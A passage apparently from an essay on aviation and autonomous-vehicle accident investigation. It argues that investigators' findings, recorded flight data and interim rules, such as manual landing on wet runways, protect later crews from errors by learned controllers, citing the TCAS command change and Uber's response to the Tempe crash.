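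ICAO's accident investigation panel decided in May 2026 to develop guidance on how investigators can use AI in their own work (Thormodsson, 2026, *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section*). Investigators would need different guidance to investigate an accident that an AI system may have caused.

### Whether investigators' findings help crews

Those who would require only predictability can object that explanations for investigators do not help the people on board. A perfect recording does not help a pilot who has 12 seconds to correct a falling speed. A manufacturer could also meet all of EASA's recording objectives with a controller that no pilot can predict.

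Investigators' findings can protect later crews by leading to redesign and training. After studies found that some pilots had misunderstood the TCAS command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", designers replaced it with a clearer one. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed how its software predicted paths and braked, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and put a second person back in each car. It also gave operators more training and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

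These improvements can take a long time. Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 flights, and the fleet using it makes 800 flights a day. If investigators need 90 days to explain the error and the manufacturer needs another 90 to correct it, the controller will make about 14 more errors, on average, before it is corrected.

A partial explanation can prevent many repeat accidents. If a replay shows within a week that the error happens only on wet runways, the airline can tell pilots to land manually on them until the manufacturer corrects the controller. The finding helps pilots predict when the controller will be unreliable, even though nobody can yet explain what the network computes from the image.

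Investigators can also study recorded data before an accident happens. EASA wants airlines to use this data to monitor safety, and manufacturers to use it to check whether conditions in service still match those they assumed during development. If a pilot notices the low thrust at 300 feet and corrects it, engineers can study the recording before another crew encounters the same error. But recordings help only if someone reviews them. Uber had the video it needed to check on its operators, but investigators found no evidence that it had reviewed any footage of the Tempe operator before the crash.
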